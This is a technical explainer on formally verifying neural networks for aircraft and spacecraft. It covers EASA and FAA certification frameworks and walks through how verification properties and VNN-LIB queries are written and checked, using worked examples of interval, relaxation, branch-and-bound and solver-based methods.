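# Formal properties for verifying neural networks in aircraft and spacecraft

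## Neural networks on aircraft and what certification asks of them

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, rather than trial runs, to show that a neural network's outputs stay within stated limits for every input in a stated set. The claim to be proved is called a property, or specification. A verifier is a program that searches for a proof and returns either a proof, a counterexample (an input for which the property fails) or no answer. Researchers began applying verifiers to aircraft networks around 2017 and later to spacecraft networks. Aviation authorities want evidence of safety before a system enters service, and the kind they accept for ordinary software is poorly suited to neural networks, so a proof that covers every input in a region is attractive. But someone must first choose the property to verify, and people in the field disagree about which properties are worth the effort.

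### The networks and their jobs

Most of the networks in this literature are feed-forward networks. Numbers enter at one end, pass through a series of layers and leave at the other, and the network keeps no memory of earlier inputs. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers from the layer before by a set of weights, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the sum. In a ReLU unit (short for rectified linear unit) that function turns a negative sum into zero and leaves a positive sum alone. For layer k, with weights W_k, biases b_k and the previous layer's outputs h_(k−1), the rule is

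h_k = max(0, W_k · h_(k−1) + b_k)

and the final layer normally leaves out the max. A unit with weights 2 and −1 and bias −3, for instance, turns the inputs 4 and 1 into 8 − 1 − 3 = 4. It turns the inputs 1 and 1 into 2 − 1 − 3 = −2, which becomes 0. For any fixed choice of which units give zero, the whole network reduces to one linear formula, so a ReLU network is a patchwork of linear pieces. With a few hundred units the number of possible pieces is astronomical.

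A training program, rather than a person, sets the network's weights. In supervised learning, the program compares the network's outputs with the desired outputs on a large set of examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights to shrink the difference. After training, the developers freeze the weights before the network goes into the aircraft.

Some of these networks advise on manoeuvres. The field's oldest test case is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early prototype chose among five advisories by looking up scores in a table too large for typical avionics memory, so researchers trained networks to reproduce the table. The networks' inputs are a few physical quantities, such as the distance to the other aircraft, the angles between the two and their speeds.

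Other networks estimate a quantity that no sensor measures directly, such as a helicopter's weight (*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, 2026) or the remaining life of a worn component. The output is a number, and an engineer can often tell roughly what range it should fall in and whether it should increase or decrease when an input increases.

A third group of networks reads camera images. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, has tested its guidance on a visual landing guidance system with the company Daedalean and on an automatic taxiing system with Boeing. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* also lists the detection of other air traffic, of obstacles on a drone's delivery pad and of debris on runways. The input to these networks is many thousands of pixel values, so verifying them takes more computation. Their properties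 are also harder to specify, because nobody can write "this image contains a runway" as a condition on pixels the way an engineer can write "distance below 500 metres" as a condition on one input of a collision avoidance network.

### How conventional avionics software earns approval

Under ARP4754, the standard for developing aircraft systems, developers assess how each function could fail and grade the severity of the effects. The grade sets a design assurance level (DAL) for the parts that perform the function: A if a failure could be catastrophic, B if hazardous, C if major, D if minor and E if it would not affect safety. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which contrasts aviation with general AI regulation, notes that software assurance levels follow directly from these system-level requirements.

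Authorities accept DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe) as the standard for the software itself. Suppose a fuel system must warn the crew when a tank falls below 200 kilograms. A high-level requirement records the threshold and the permitted delay. Low-level requirements describe the comparison and the timer in enough detail for a programmer to code them. The developers keep records that let a reviewer trace the warning down to the lines of code that implement it, and any of those lines back up to the warning. With this two-way traceability, reviewers can find requirements that were never implemented and code that no requirement calls for.

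Engineers also derive test cases from the requirements (just above 200 kilograms, exactly 200, just below), run them, and then measure how much of the code the tests exercised. At DAL C the tests must reach every statement. At DAL B they must also take every branch both ways, and at DAL A they must also show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. If no requirement-based test reaches a piece of code, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may have no purpose.

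DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, lets a developer replace some of these reviews and tests with proof. The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning, the developer must state and justify every assumption, and the method must be sound, meaning that it never declares a false property true. A developer who relies on the verifier's output without checking it must also qualify the verifier as a tool. A developer who uses proof instead of measuring coverage must show, among other things, that the requirements are complete, meaning that they specify an output for all input conditions and input conditions for every output. Completeness is easy enough to show for a fuel warning, but it is the hardest of these conditions to meet for a learned function, because developers tend to choose learning where they cannot write out the desired output for every input.

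### Why learned weights have no requirement above them

An individual weight in a neural network does not correspond to any particular requirement. Its value comes from optimisation over the training data, and it contributes a little to the output for many inputs. SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing a standard for machine learning in aviation. In their presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), they state that data-driven engineering has replaced knowledge-driven engineering, that humans cannot directly understand the resulting design, and that the low-level design the machine developed does not trace directly to functional needs. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) likewise attribute the shortcomings of DO-178 to the shift from requirements to data as the driver of development.

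Coverage measurement also fails. The code that runs a ReLU network is a short loop of multiplications, additions and comparisons with zero, and a single input will normally exercise every statement and both outcomes of the comparison. A developer can therefore reach full coverage with the first test, even if the network gives the wrong advice half the time.

All this is often put down to a lack of determinism, but a frozen network is a fixed function. Apart from small rounding differences between machines, it gives the same output for the same input every time. This matters because a verifier can prove something about a network only if the network is a fixed function. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that traceability assumes the same input will always give the same output, and that a trained network breaks the assumption. It quotes an earlier joint report by EASA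 and Daedalean, in which "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic". The quotation is right, but it doesn't quite support the argument, because the statistical part is the training that turns examples into weights.

With a neural network, the chain still has a requirement at the top and an executable at the bottom, but no readable design in between. One way to connect the two is to state what the network must do as a formal property and check the finished network directly against it. This works only for the parts of the requirement that someone can state formally.

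### EASA's objectives

EASA addresses the missing middle with learning assurance, its term for the evidence that developers built and checked a learned model with enough rigour. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, from a research project on approving machine learning, describes it as an adaptation of development assurance to learning-based approaches. EASA gives the details in a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, and published Issue 02 in March 2024. Level 1 covers systems that assist a human, and Level 2 covers teams of humans and AI. The paper consists of numbered objectives, many followed by an "anticipated means of compliance". EASA says the paper is not yet definitive guidance.

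The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the learned component is designed to work. The applicant lists the operating parameters, gives each a range, and records where one parameter's range depends on another's value, as an aircraft's possible speeds depend on its altitude. Experts then review the list for correctness and completeness. The inputs that a formal property covers (its precondition) should lie within the ODD, and a full set of properties would ideally cover all of it.

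EASA distinguishes between stability and robustness, though the verification literature usually treats them as one idea. Stability concerns small fluctuations in normal operation, such as sensor noise. Robustness concerns adverse conditions: fog and snow for a camera, inputs outside the ODD, and adversarial inputs chosen to make the model fail. Both can be expressed mathematically as local robustness, but for disturbances of different sizes and kinds. Local robustness holds when the output stays the same, or within a stated margin, for every input within a stated distance of a given one.

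The table below pairs the main objectives with the kinds of property that could support them. EASA does not assign property types to objectives, so the pairing is an interpretation of its wording. A required-output property specifies the acceptable answers in an input region, such as "never advise a left turn here". An output bound limits the output throughout a region. Monotonicity means that when one input rises and the others stay fixed, the output can change only in the required direction. A reference model is the table, formula or simulation that a network replaces. Scene-level properties describe changes in what a camera views, and closed-loop properties describe the network together with the aircraft it influences.

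| Objective | EASA's wording, in brief | Property that could serve as evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM-02 | Capture "model robustness and stability metrics and acceptable levels" | None directly; this objective supplies the distances and margins for local robustness | Whether the chosen levels match real disturbances |
| LM-04, LM-14 | "Provide quantifiable generalisation bounds", then verify them with test data | Agreement with a reference model over a whole region | Errors in the reference; functions that have none |
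| LM-10 | "Requirements-based verification of the trained model behaviour" | Required outputs, output bounds, monotonicity | Requirements that nobody can express as sets of inputs and outputs |
| LM-11 | "An analysis on the stability of the learning algorithms" | None; the objective concerns training, not one finished network | Everything |
| LM-12 | Verify the trained model's stability, "covering the whole AI/ML constituent ODD" | Local robustness at the scale of sensor noise | Inputs far from the points checked |
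| LM-13 | Verify robustness "in adverse conditions" | Local robustness to larger disturbances; scene-level properties | Conditions nobody has modelled |
| LM-16 | Confirm that verification activities "are complete" | A set of properties whose preconditions together fill the ODD | Whether the required outputs are strict enough |
| IMP-06 | Verify that implementation "has not adversely altered the defined model properties" | Agreement between the trained and the implemented network, within a tolerance | Faults in the hardware or compiler |
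| IMP-09, IMP-10 | Verify the stability and robustness of the implemented model | The same properties as for LM-12 and LM-13, proved on the implemented version | As for LM-12 and LM-13 |
| IMP-11, DA-10 | Verify the model's behaviour once integrated, and each requirement on the component | Closed-loop properties, for part of the task | Tests on the target hardware, which EASA calls necessary |

Formal methods appear by name in only a few places. Under LM-13, EASA calls them a promising means of compliance but says that they currently "appear to be limited to local evaluations". It suggests only using an optimisation program to search for adversarial inputs, adding those inputs to the data and retraining, which does not prove that the network satisfies a property. EASA's judgement that formal methods are limited to local evaluations was fair for camera networks, but it seems too harsh for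 networks with few inputs. By 2024, researchers had already proved ACAS Xu properties over large regions of a five-input space, well beyond the area around single points.

EASA uses stronger language in IMP-06, which covers the step from the trained model to the version that runs on the aircraft. Developers convert file formats, change the arithmetic and compile the model. EASA expects this step to require specific verification methods, and gives formal methods as its example. EASA first asks the applicant to list the properties that the conversion must preserve, and an applicant who stated none during training will have little to list.

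EASA recommends testing against requirements for LM-10 but does not require it, so proof could be an alternative. EASA calls such testing necessary for IMP-11, the corresponding check on the integrated component, and names two test environments: the target platform alone, and the platform connected to its subsystem and sensors. A proof can therefore reduce the testing of the trained model but not replace the final tests on real equipment. ForMuLA, a joint project of EASA and Collins Aerospace, used an estimator of component wear to try out formal methods against several of these objectives.

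#### Generalisation

The objectives on generalisation sit least comfortably with formal properties. A model generalises if it performs about as well on new inputs as on the data that shaped it. Write E_in for the error on the training data and E_out for the expected error in operation. The bound that EASA wants is a statement of the form

P( |E_out − E_in| < ε ) > 1 − δ

where ε is the gap the applicant tolerates, δ is the chance of exceeding it, and the probability runs over the data sets that the applicant might have drawn. One classical result puts the gap below

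√( (d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N )

for N training examples and a model family of complexity d (its Vapnik–Chervonenkis, or VC, dimension). Take d = 10,000, which is low for a modern network, with a million examples and δ of one in a million. The formula gives about 0.23. If the error is the share of wrong answers, a model that errs on 1% of its training data could then err on 24% of cases in flight without contradicting the bound. Bringing the gap down to 0.01 would take about 1.2 billion examples. EASA concedes that for large models these bounds are often too loose without an unreasonable amount of data. In the meantime it points to bounds that come from a large separate test set and do not depend on the model's complexity.

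Even a tight bound of this kind limits only the average error, so the network could still be wrong on every input in some small region. A formal property is meant to rule out such a region. The two kinds of evidence overlap in one case. If a verifier proves that a network stays within some margin of its reference model for every input in the ODD, then the average difference is also within that margin, whatever mix of inputs the aircraft meets there, and no sampling argument is needed. This only works for networks that replace something already trusted, which excludes nearly all camera functions.

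#### Covering the ODD

LM-16 requires applicants to cover all *pairs* of ODD parameters when they evaluate performance, but the whole ODD when they check stability. If an ODD has 12 parameters and each range is divided into ten intervals, the pairs give 66 × 100 = 6,600 combinations, which is a manageable test campaign, while the whole ODD has a trillion cells. EASA suggests dividing the ODD into cells of this sort to judge whether data sets are complete, and *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) calls the resulting demand for evidence "a significant engineering hurdle".

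If the stability requirement is taken literally, testing cannot establish it for any ODD of that size, because each test checks only one point. A verifier can check a whole cell at once, and sometimes a region of very many cells. This is probably the best opportunity for formal methods in the concept paper, although EASA does not mention them there. The requirement would still be hard to meet, because a few hundred local robustness proofs around test points would leave almost all of the ODD unverified.

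### Which of the rules are still drafts

On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment and its first regulatory proposal on AI. The NPA differs from the earlier concept paper mainly in legal form. The concept paper offers early guidance, while the NPA proposes detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, with acceptable means of compliance. EASA presents these specifications as its response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the framework covers supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2. EASA told the trade publication Halldale, in *Navigating the Runway*, that the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system's function may be and rules out learning during operation. The framework still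 includes verification of performance and robustness.

The NPA is still a proposal. Public comments closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA's responses were pending. A second proposal, to adapt the general framework to domains such as airworthiness and air traffic management, is still to come. Pilots' representatives want no special terms for AI. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that systems whose inputs and decisions nobody can track are unsuitable for safety-critical work. A strict reading of that position would exclude most neural networks, even those with formally proven properties.

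Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper came out on 3 June 2026. EASA (2026) took comments until 12 August, and the document page still lists it as proposed. The issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward instead of from labelled examples, along with symbolic AI and Level 3 applications, where a human may be remote or absent. Reinforcement learning matters for verification because developers often use it to train controllers, and a controller's safety depends on a long sequence of outputs, so verifying properties of single outputs covers only part of it.

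The industry standard from the joint EUROCAE and SAE committee mentioned above, ED-324/ARP6983, is narrower than either. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE presented the scope of its first issue, based on a seventh draft. The draft covers only supervised learning, with no adaptation in service, and goes no higher than DAL C or the equivalent levels for air traffic systems. A developer therefore cannot use the standard if the hazard assessment assigns level A or B. A network that steers an aircraft without a pilot able to catch its mistakes would normally be assigned one of those two levels, where the case for proof is strongest.

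The presentation describes the draft's approach with the phrase "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This is a statistical view of safety that starts from an acceptable error rate. Formal properties can fit within it as a way of verifying particular requirements, but a proof that some error never happens is extra.

ED-324 has not been published, as far as its developers' records show. When the committee gave the presentation, after about 1,800 comments on a first ballot, it was aiming for June 2026. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) recorded it as unpublished on 2 October 2026. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page, which lists a 7 December meeting as upcoming, describes it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. Companion reports on use cases and reinforcement learning have targets in June 2027. Anyone who wants certification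 credit for a formal property today therefore has to agree the terms with the authority for each project.

### The American position

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, has published less detailed guidance. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, of July 2024, sets out principles but has no counterpart to EASA's numbered objectives. The FAA wants to work through the existing safety system, move in small steps from lower-risk uses, and rely on industry consensus standards where it can. It distinguishes learned AI, which is fixed before it enters service, from learning AI, which keeps changing. EASA and the ED-324 committee make much the same distinction, which suits formal verification because a proof about one set of weights no longer applies once the weights change. The FAA has also supported work on overarching properties,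 a short set of general criteria that could replace the detailed objectives of standards like DO-178C.

American and European work comes together in the joint standard, ED-324, a draft of which was presented at an FAA technical meeting in August 2025. If ED-324 is published in roughly its current form, it will probably be the first document on learned systems that applicants can use with both the FAA and EASA, though each authority would still have to accept it.

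American research also points to a need for new rules. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran from September 2021 to September 2024, reviews current verification methods and recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes. This research report is not binding, and some of its assessment is at least two years old. It covers run-time assurance more fully than EASA's learning objectives do. In run-time assurance, a monitor watches a complex component during flight and switches control to a simpler one when a limit approaches. The developer then mainly has to prove properties of the monitor, the backup and the switchover, and the network can remain largely unproved as long as the monitor acts in time.

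## How a property is written and checked

A formal property of a neural network nearly always has the same shape, whichever of EASA's objectives it supports. For a network f, a set of inputs X and a set of acceptable outputs Y, it states that

for every x in X, f(x) lies in Y

The precondition describes a set of inputs X, and the postcondition describes a set of allowed outputs Y. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) writes the property as f(X) ⊆ Y, which means that every output the network f can produce from an input in X must be in Y. A few properties, such as monotonicity, compare two runs of the network. They can be written in the same form if f stands for two copies of the network side by side.

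A network with two inputs, two ReLU units and one output is enough to show how verifiers work:

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

At most one of the two terms can be above zero, so y is the distance between x1 and x2. Suppose the network compares two fuel sensors that each read between 0 and 1,000 kilograms, and the software divides each reading by 1,000. Both inputs then lie in [0,1], and y is the disagreement in thousands of kilograms. A verifier has to determine from the weights alone whether a requirement on y holds. The requirement "the reported disagreement never exceeds 1,500 kilograms", or y ≤ 1.5, is true because two numbers between 0 and 1 are never more than 1 apart. The requirement "the reported disagreement never exceeds 900 kilograms", or y ≤ 0.9, is false because readings of 1,000 and 0 give y = 1.

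### Searching for a counterexample

No program can try every point in X. Verifiers therefore turn the question round and search for an x in X whose output lies outside Y. In the notation of Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, they look for an x that satisfies

P(x) ∧ ¬Q(f(x))

where P is the precondition and Q the postcondition. One such point settles the matter, and anyone can confirm it by running the network. If the verifier shows that no such point exists, it has proved the property. The reversal is also convenient, because verifiers build on general-purpose solvers from logic and optimisation, and those solvers either find a solution to a set of constraints or report that there is none.

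A query describes a failure, so the desired answer is "unsatisfiable", meaning that no allowed input produces that failure. VNN-COMP, the field's annual verification competition, follows this convention, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026).

Negating a postcondition can change its logical form. Suppose a network scores five possible advisories and the third must have the highest score throughout some region. The postcondition is a list of comparisons joined by "and":

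y3 > y1 and y3 > y2 and y3 > y4 and y3 > y5

The property fails if any one of them fails, so the query joins the opposite comparisons by "or":

y1 ≥ y3 or y2 ≥ y3 or y4 ≥ y3 or y5 ≥ y3

A verifier can treat this disjunction as four separate searches, one for each rival, and the property holds only if none of them finds a counterexample. An image classifier with 1,000 classes needs 999 searches. With ≥ in the query, a tie counts as a failure. The software on the aircraft will break a tie by its own rule, so the engineer has to decide whether this difference is acceptable.

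### From a sentence to a query

One example is the requirement that the fuel comparator never reports more than 1,500 kilograms while both sensors read between 0 and 1,000. The engineer first determines which physical quantities the network receives, in what order and in what units. Training software usually rescales each quantity, often by subtracting the average and dividing by the range, so that a distance in tens of thousands of feet does not outweigh an angle in radians. The engineer must rescale every limit in the requirement with the same rule and constants. Here the rule subtracts 0 and divides by 1,000, so 1,000 becomes 1 and 1,500 becomes 1.5.

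Next the engineer writes the limits as linear constraints, which compare a weighted sum of variables with a constant. Most verifiers expect this form, and it restricts which preconditions the engineer can express. For example, if the network receives the intruder's position as two coordinates, "the intruder is within 500 metres" describes a circle. Its formula contains squared terms, so the engineer must replace the circle with a polygon. The ACAS Xu properties avoid this problem because those networks take distance itself as an input.

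The engineer then negates the postcondition and writes everything in VNN-LIB, the query language that most verifiers accept. In version 2.0, after a line that gives the version, the fuel query reads:

```
(declare-network comparator
  (declare-input  X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 1.5))
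```

The first three lines declare a network with two inputs and one output. The next four state the precondition, and the last states the negated postcondition. A counterexample must satisfy all the assertions. The query contains no weights, so when the engineer starts the verifier, a command matches the name "comparator" to a file that holds the trained network.

Mistakes in the conversion are dangerous because a query that no output could satisfy gives the same result as a property that holds. Suppose the engineer checks the false 900-kilogram requirement but forgets to rescale the limit, and writes Y[0] > 900. The network never outputs more than 1, so the verifier correctly returns "unsatisfiable", and the false requirement passes. Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the distance between the quantities in the problem and the numbers in the network. A verifier that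 receives only the network and the query cannot detect an error there. A simple precaution is to query something known to happen. A disagreement of more than 500 kilograms is possible, so if the verifier reports that Y[0] > 500 is unsatisfiable, the units are wrong.

### The network file and the query language

The network is normally stored in an ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) file, which contains its weights and a graph of its operations, such as matrix multiplications and ReLUs. Training tools can export ONNX files and run-time software can execute them, so the verifier can examine the file that will run in service instead of a separate mathematical copy. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason for keeping the network outside the query. However, a proof about the ONNX file covers the trained network only if the export was faithful.

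ONNX also has no formal semantics, or exact mathematical definition of what each operation computes. Cordeiro and colleagues found that its documentation describes convolution, the basic operation of most camera networks, in a single sentence without a formula, and refers readers to other software packages for details of several other operations. This complicates certification, because under DO-333 notation should have a precise mathematical meaning. A working group formed in 2024 to define a safety-related subset of ONNX, but had announced no release date when Roy and colleagues wrote.

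VNN-LIB had a similar problem. Version 1.0 borrowed its notation from SMT-LIB, a standard language for logic solvers, but never defined its own grammar, so tool developers wrote their own parsers and ended up accepting incompatible variants. It was also verbose. A local robustness query for a small image of a handwritten digit, which takes one line of mathematics, ran to a couple of thousand lines. Version 2.0, which appeared in 2026, mainly widens what an engineer can express:

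| What the engineer needs to state | VNN-LIB 1.0 | VNN-LIB 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A network with several inputs or outputs, such as an image plus sensor data | One input array and one output array only | Any number, each with a name, number type and shape |
| A property of two copies of one network, such as monotonicity | Merge the copies into a single ONNX file first | Declare a second network `equal-to` the first |
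| A comparison between a network and its retrained or compressed version | The same merging | Declare the second network `isomorphic-to` the first: same graph, different weights |
| A condition on a value inside the network | No way to express it | `declare-hidden` |
| Whether the numbers are exact or rounded | No way to express it | A type such as `float32`, or `real` |

Merging produced an ONNX file that nobody would deploy. The file also did not mark the two halves as copies, so the verifier could not reuse bounds from one half in the other. The type `real` in the fuel query lets the verifier treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, although the aircraft will run it in rounded arithmetic. Many verifiers already did this without notifying the user.

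Version 2.0 also defines the mathematical meaning of a query precisely, and Roy and colleagues checked the definition for consistency in the proof assistant Agda. They list what any network format, including ONNX, must supply (such as its number types and the function that each output computes) and define the meaning of a query relative to that list. VNN-LIB therefore does not need a new version each time ONNX changes, but a query is only as precise as the supplied account of ONNX. Because the query does not identify the network, a certification record would have to include the ONNX file and the version numbers of both VNN-LIB and ONNX. Roy and colleagues note that people sometimes omit the version numbers.

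Adoption has been quick. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026 came with a 2.0 version, though the tools fell back on 1.0 when they did not support a construct. Engineers still have to negate the property by hand. Cordeiro and colleagues describe two higher-level languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, that let engineers write "for all" directly and have software translate it.

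### Interval propagation

The cheapest way to check the fuel requirement is to replace every number in the network's calculation with a range. Both inputs lie in [0,1], so x1 − x2 is at least 0 − 1 and at most 1 − 0, which gives [−1,1]. The same holds for x2 − x1. ReLU turns each range into [0,1]. Adding the two gives

y ∈ [0,1] + [0,1] = [0,2]

The upper bound of 2 is correct, but it is above 1.5, so it neither proves nor disproves the property. *Introducing DECOMON* (Ducoffe, 2025), a presentation of an open-source verification library in Airbus's public code repository, labels this outcome "maybe robust".

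The bound is twice the true maximum because interval arithmetic treats the two units as unrelated. It allows x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 to both equal 1, which is impossible for any single input. Lemesle and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which x lies in [−1,1] and interval arithmetic puts x − x in [−2,2], although the answer is always 0. In a network where every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer, these lost dependencies accumulate from layer to layer. The method is very fast because it takes only about twice as much computation as running the network once.

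### Linear relaxation

A verifier can keep track of the connections by bounding each unit with linear formulas in the inputs instead of constants. A ReLU unit whose input z always stays on one side of zero is already linear and needs no approximation. If z can range from a negative value l to a positive value u, a straight line from one end of the ReLU curve to the other lies on or above the curve:

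ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

For z in [−1,1] the line is (z + 1)/2. Substituting it for both units of the fuel network gives

y ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + (x2 − x1 + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel, and the bound of 1 proves y ≤ 1.5. It also happens to be the exact maximum.

*When to Trust AI*, a survey of these methods by Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), explains that any line αz with α between 0 and 1 serves as a lower bound. The choice of α affects how tight the bound is. With α = 1 for the first unit and 0 for the second, the fuel network's lower bound is y ≥ x1 − x2, which can be as low as −1. With the same α for both, the terms cancel again and y ≥ 0, which is exact. A verifier can therefore search for the slopes that give the tightest bound, since a worse choice within this range loosens the bound but never makes it wrong.

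The relaxation is not usually exact. A small network in Kwiatkowska and Zhang's survey contains the expression

ReLU(x1 + x2) + 3·ReLU(x1 − x2)

with both inputs in [−1,1]. Its true maximum is 6, at x1 = 1 and x2 = −1. Interval arithmetic gives 8, and linear relaxation gives 7. A verifier that relied on the relaxation could not prove a limit of 6.5, although the limit holds.

Tools differ in how they carry the linear bounds through the network. Forward propagation works from the inputs to the output. Backward propagation, which the widely used CROWN method follows, starts with the output and substitutes each layer's bounds until only inputs remain, as in the calculation for y above. It usually gives tighter bounds, but it needs the range of every ReLU's input beforehand, which the verifier has to calculate separately.

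PyRAT, the verifier that Lemesle and colleagues built, can also represent ranges as zonotopes, in which each quantity is a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns that lie between −1 and 1. The fuel inputs become 0.5 + 0.5e1 and 0.5 + 0.5e2. The two differences are then 0.5e1 − 0.5e2 and its negative, which preserves the connection between them that interval arithmetic loses.

### Branch and bound

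When the bounds are too loose, a verifier can split the problem into cases and bound each one separately. For the fuel network, it can split on the sign of x1 − x2. If x1 ≥ x2, the second ReLU gives zero and y = x1 − x2. If x1 < x2, the first ReLU gives zero and y = x2 − x1. Plain interval arithmetic then shows that y is at most 1 in both cases, which is below 1.5, so the property holds. One split is also enough for the looser example, where splitting on the sign of x1 + x2 lowers the relaxed bound from 7 to 6 in both halves.

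The verifier can instead split the input region. Splitting the range of x1 at 0.5 gives two rectangles, and interval arithmetic bounds y by 1.5 on each, which is just enough for the proof. Splitting the range of x2 as well gives four squares, each with a bound of 1. Input splitting works well for networks with few inputs, such as those for collision avoidance. For an image with thousands of pixels, halving one pixel's range hardly changes the bounds, so splitting on ReLU units usually works better. The main difficulty is choosing the next split, which verifiers do by estimating which one will tighten the bounds most.

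Branch and bound can refute a property as well as prove one. The relaxed bound of 1 neither proves nor refutes y ≤ 0.9. When x1 ≥ x2, the network is the linear formula x1 − x2, which is largest at the corner (1,0), where y = 1. Running the network on that input confirms the counterexample. In practice, verifiers usually try a quick search for counterexamples first, because finding one makes the bounding unnecessary. If the search finds none, the property may still be false, as Ducoffe also warns.

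A verifier is complete if it always reaches an answer, given enough time. Interval propagation and linear relaxation alone are sound but incomplete. Branch and bound is complete for a ReLU network if it splits on whether each unit is active and solves the remaining linear problems exactly, because there are finitely many cases. Splitting the input range instead does not always guarantee completeness. For example, when interval arithmetic is used to bound x − x, halving the range of x halves the error but never removes it, so the verifier could keep splitting forever without proving that the result is at most 0.

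### Mixed-integer and SMT solving

Mixed-integer programming hands the case analysis to a general optimisation solver. For each ReLU unit whose sign is uncertain, the encoding adds a switch δ that must be 0 or 1. Write z for the unit's input and a for its output. With z in [−1,1], the constraints are

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ δ, a ≤ z + (1 − δ)

The second and fourth constraints force a = z when δ = 1, and the first and third force a = 0 when δ = 0, so the encoding is exact. For the fuel network, the solver receives these constraints for both units, the input ranges and the condition a1 + a2 > 1.5. None of the four settings of the two switches allows a solution, so the property holds.

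If δ could take fractional values, adding the last two constraints would give 2a ≤ z + 1, so a could be at most (z + 1)/2, the line from the linear relaxation. A mixed-integer solver typically starts from this relaxed problem and then fixes the switches one at a time, which is a form of branch and bound.

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers combine logical reasoning with arithmetic. Reluplex, an early SMT-based verifier for neural networks, extends the simplex method, the standard procedure for systems of linear constraints. It first finds values that satisfy every constraint except the ReLU rules, then repairs the units that break those rules. For the query y > 1.5, it might start with x1 = x2 = 0.5 and both unit outputs at 0.8. Both units break the rule, because an input of 0 should give an output of 0. Raising x1 − x2 to 0.8 repairs the first unit but lowers x2 − x1 to −0.8, and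 repairing the second unit undoes the first repair. After a set number of failed repairs, Reluplex splits on the sign of the unit's input and finds a contradiction in each case. Because it splits only when repairs fail, it avoids many of the cases that a full enumeration would visit.

Both approaches are complete, and both can take exponential time. The most effective tools now combine branch and bound with adjustable linear bounds, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025). α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP 2026, follows this design. It adjusts the slopes of the bounds on a graphics processor and uses each split to update the bounds. It also uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks.

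A verifier can also work backwards from the output and compute the set of inputs that lead to it, called the preimage. In the fuel network, the inputs that break y ≤ 0.9 form two small triangles, at the corners (1,0) and (0,1), which together cover 1% of the square. An engineer can then see where the requirement fails and over how large a region, rather than just one failing input. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe a type of property that requires the postcondition to hold on at least a stated share of the input region. The fuel network satisfies y ≤ 0.9 on 99% of its region. This share is measured by volume, so it equals the probability of a correct output only if every combination of readings is equally likely.

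### How hard the problem is

Splitting can double the number of cases for each ReLU unit whose sign is uncertain, so 40 such units could mean a trillion cases. Complexity theory gives some reason to doubt that a much better method exists. The basic problem is to decide whether any input in X leads to an output in a given set. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired flaws in an earlier proof and showed that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. This means that a computer can quickly check a proposed "yes" answer, and that every other problem with this feature can be translated into this one. The problem remains hard even with one hidden layer and one output. An earlier paper, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), attributes the difficulty to the number of ReLU units. Proving that a property holds is the complementary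 problem, which *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) classifies as coNP-complete even for ReLU networks four units wide.

Checking a property can be difficult because a network can encode a logic puzzle. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) builds a ReLU network from a 3-SAT formula, a list of clauses that each require at least one of three true-or-false conditions to hold. The network has one input per variable, and for true-or-false inputs its output y is the number of clauses satisfied. Inputs in between never produce a higher output than the true-or-false input they round to. For a formula with m clauses, proving y ≤ m − ½ therefore proves that no assignment satisfies the whole formula. A formula with 50 variables and 200 clauses needs only 601 units.

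Wurm uses this construction to compare types of property. Checking an output range and checking monotonicity are both coNP-complete for ReLU networks, so checking monotonicity is exactly as hard as certifying robustness in the worst case. An earlier study of rules extracted from networks had classified monotonicity the same way. Given software that rewrites the query, existing verifiers can handle output range, monotonicity and robustness, and worst-case complexity is no reason to prefer one of these properties. Actual running times can still differ, since a monotonicity check on two copies of a network has twice as many ReLU units.

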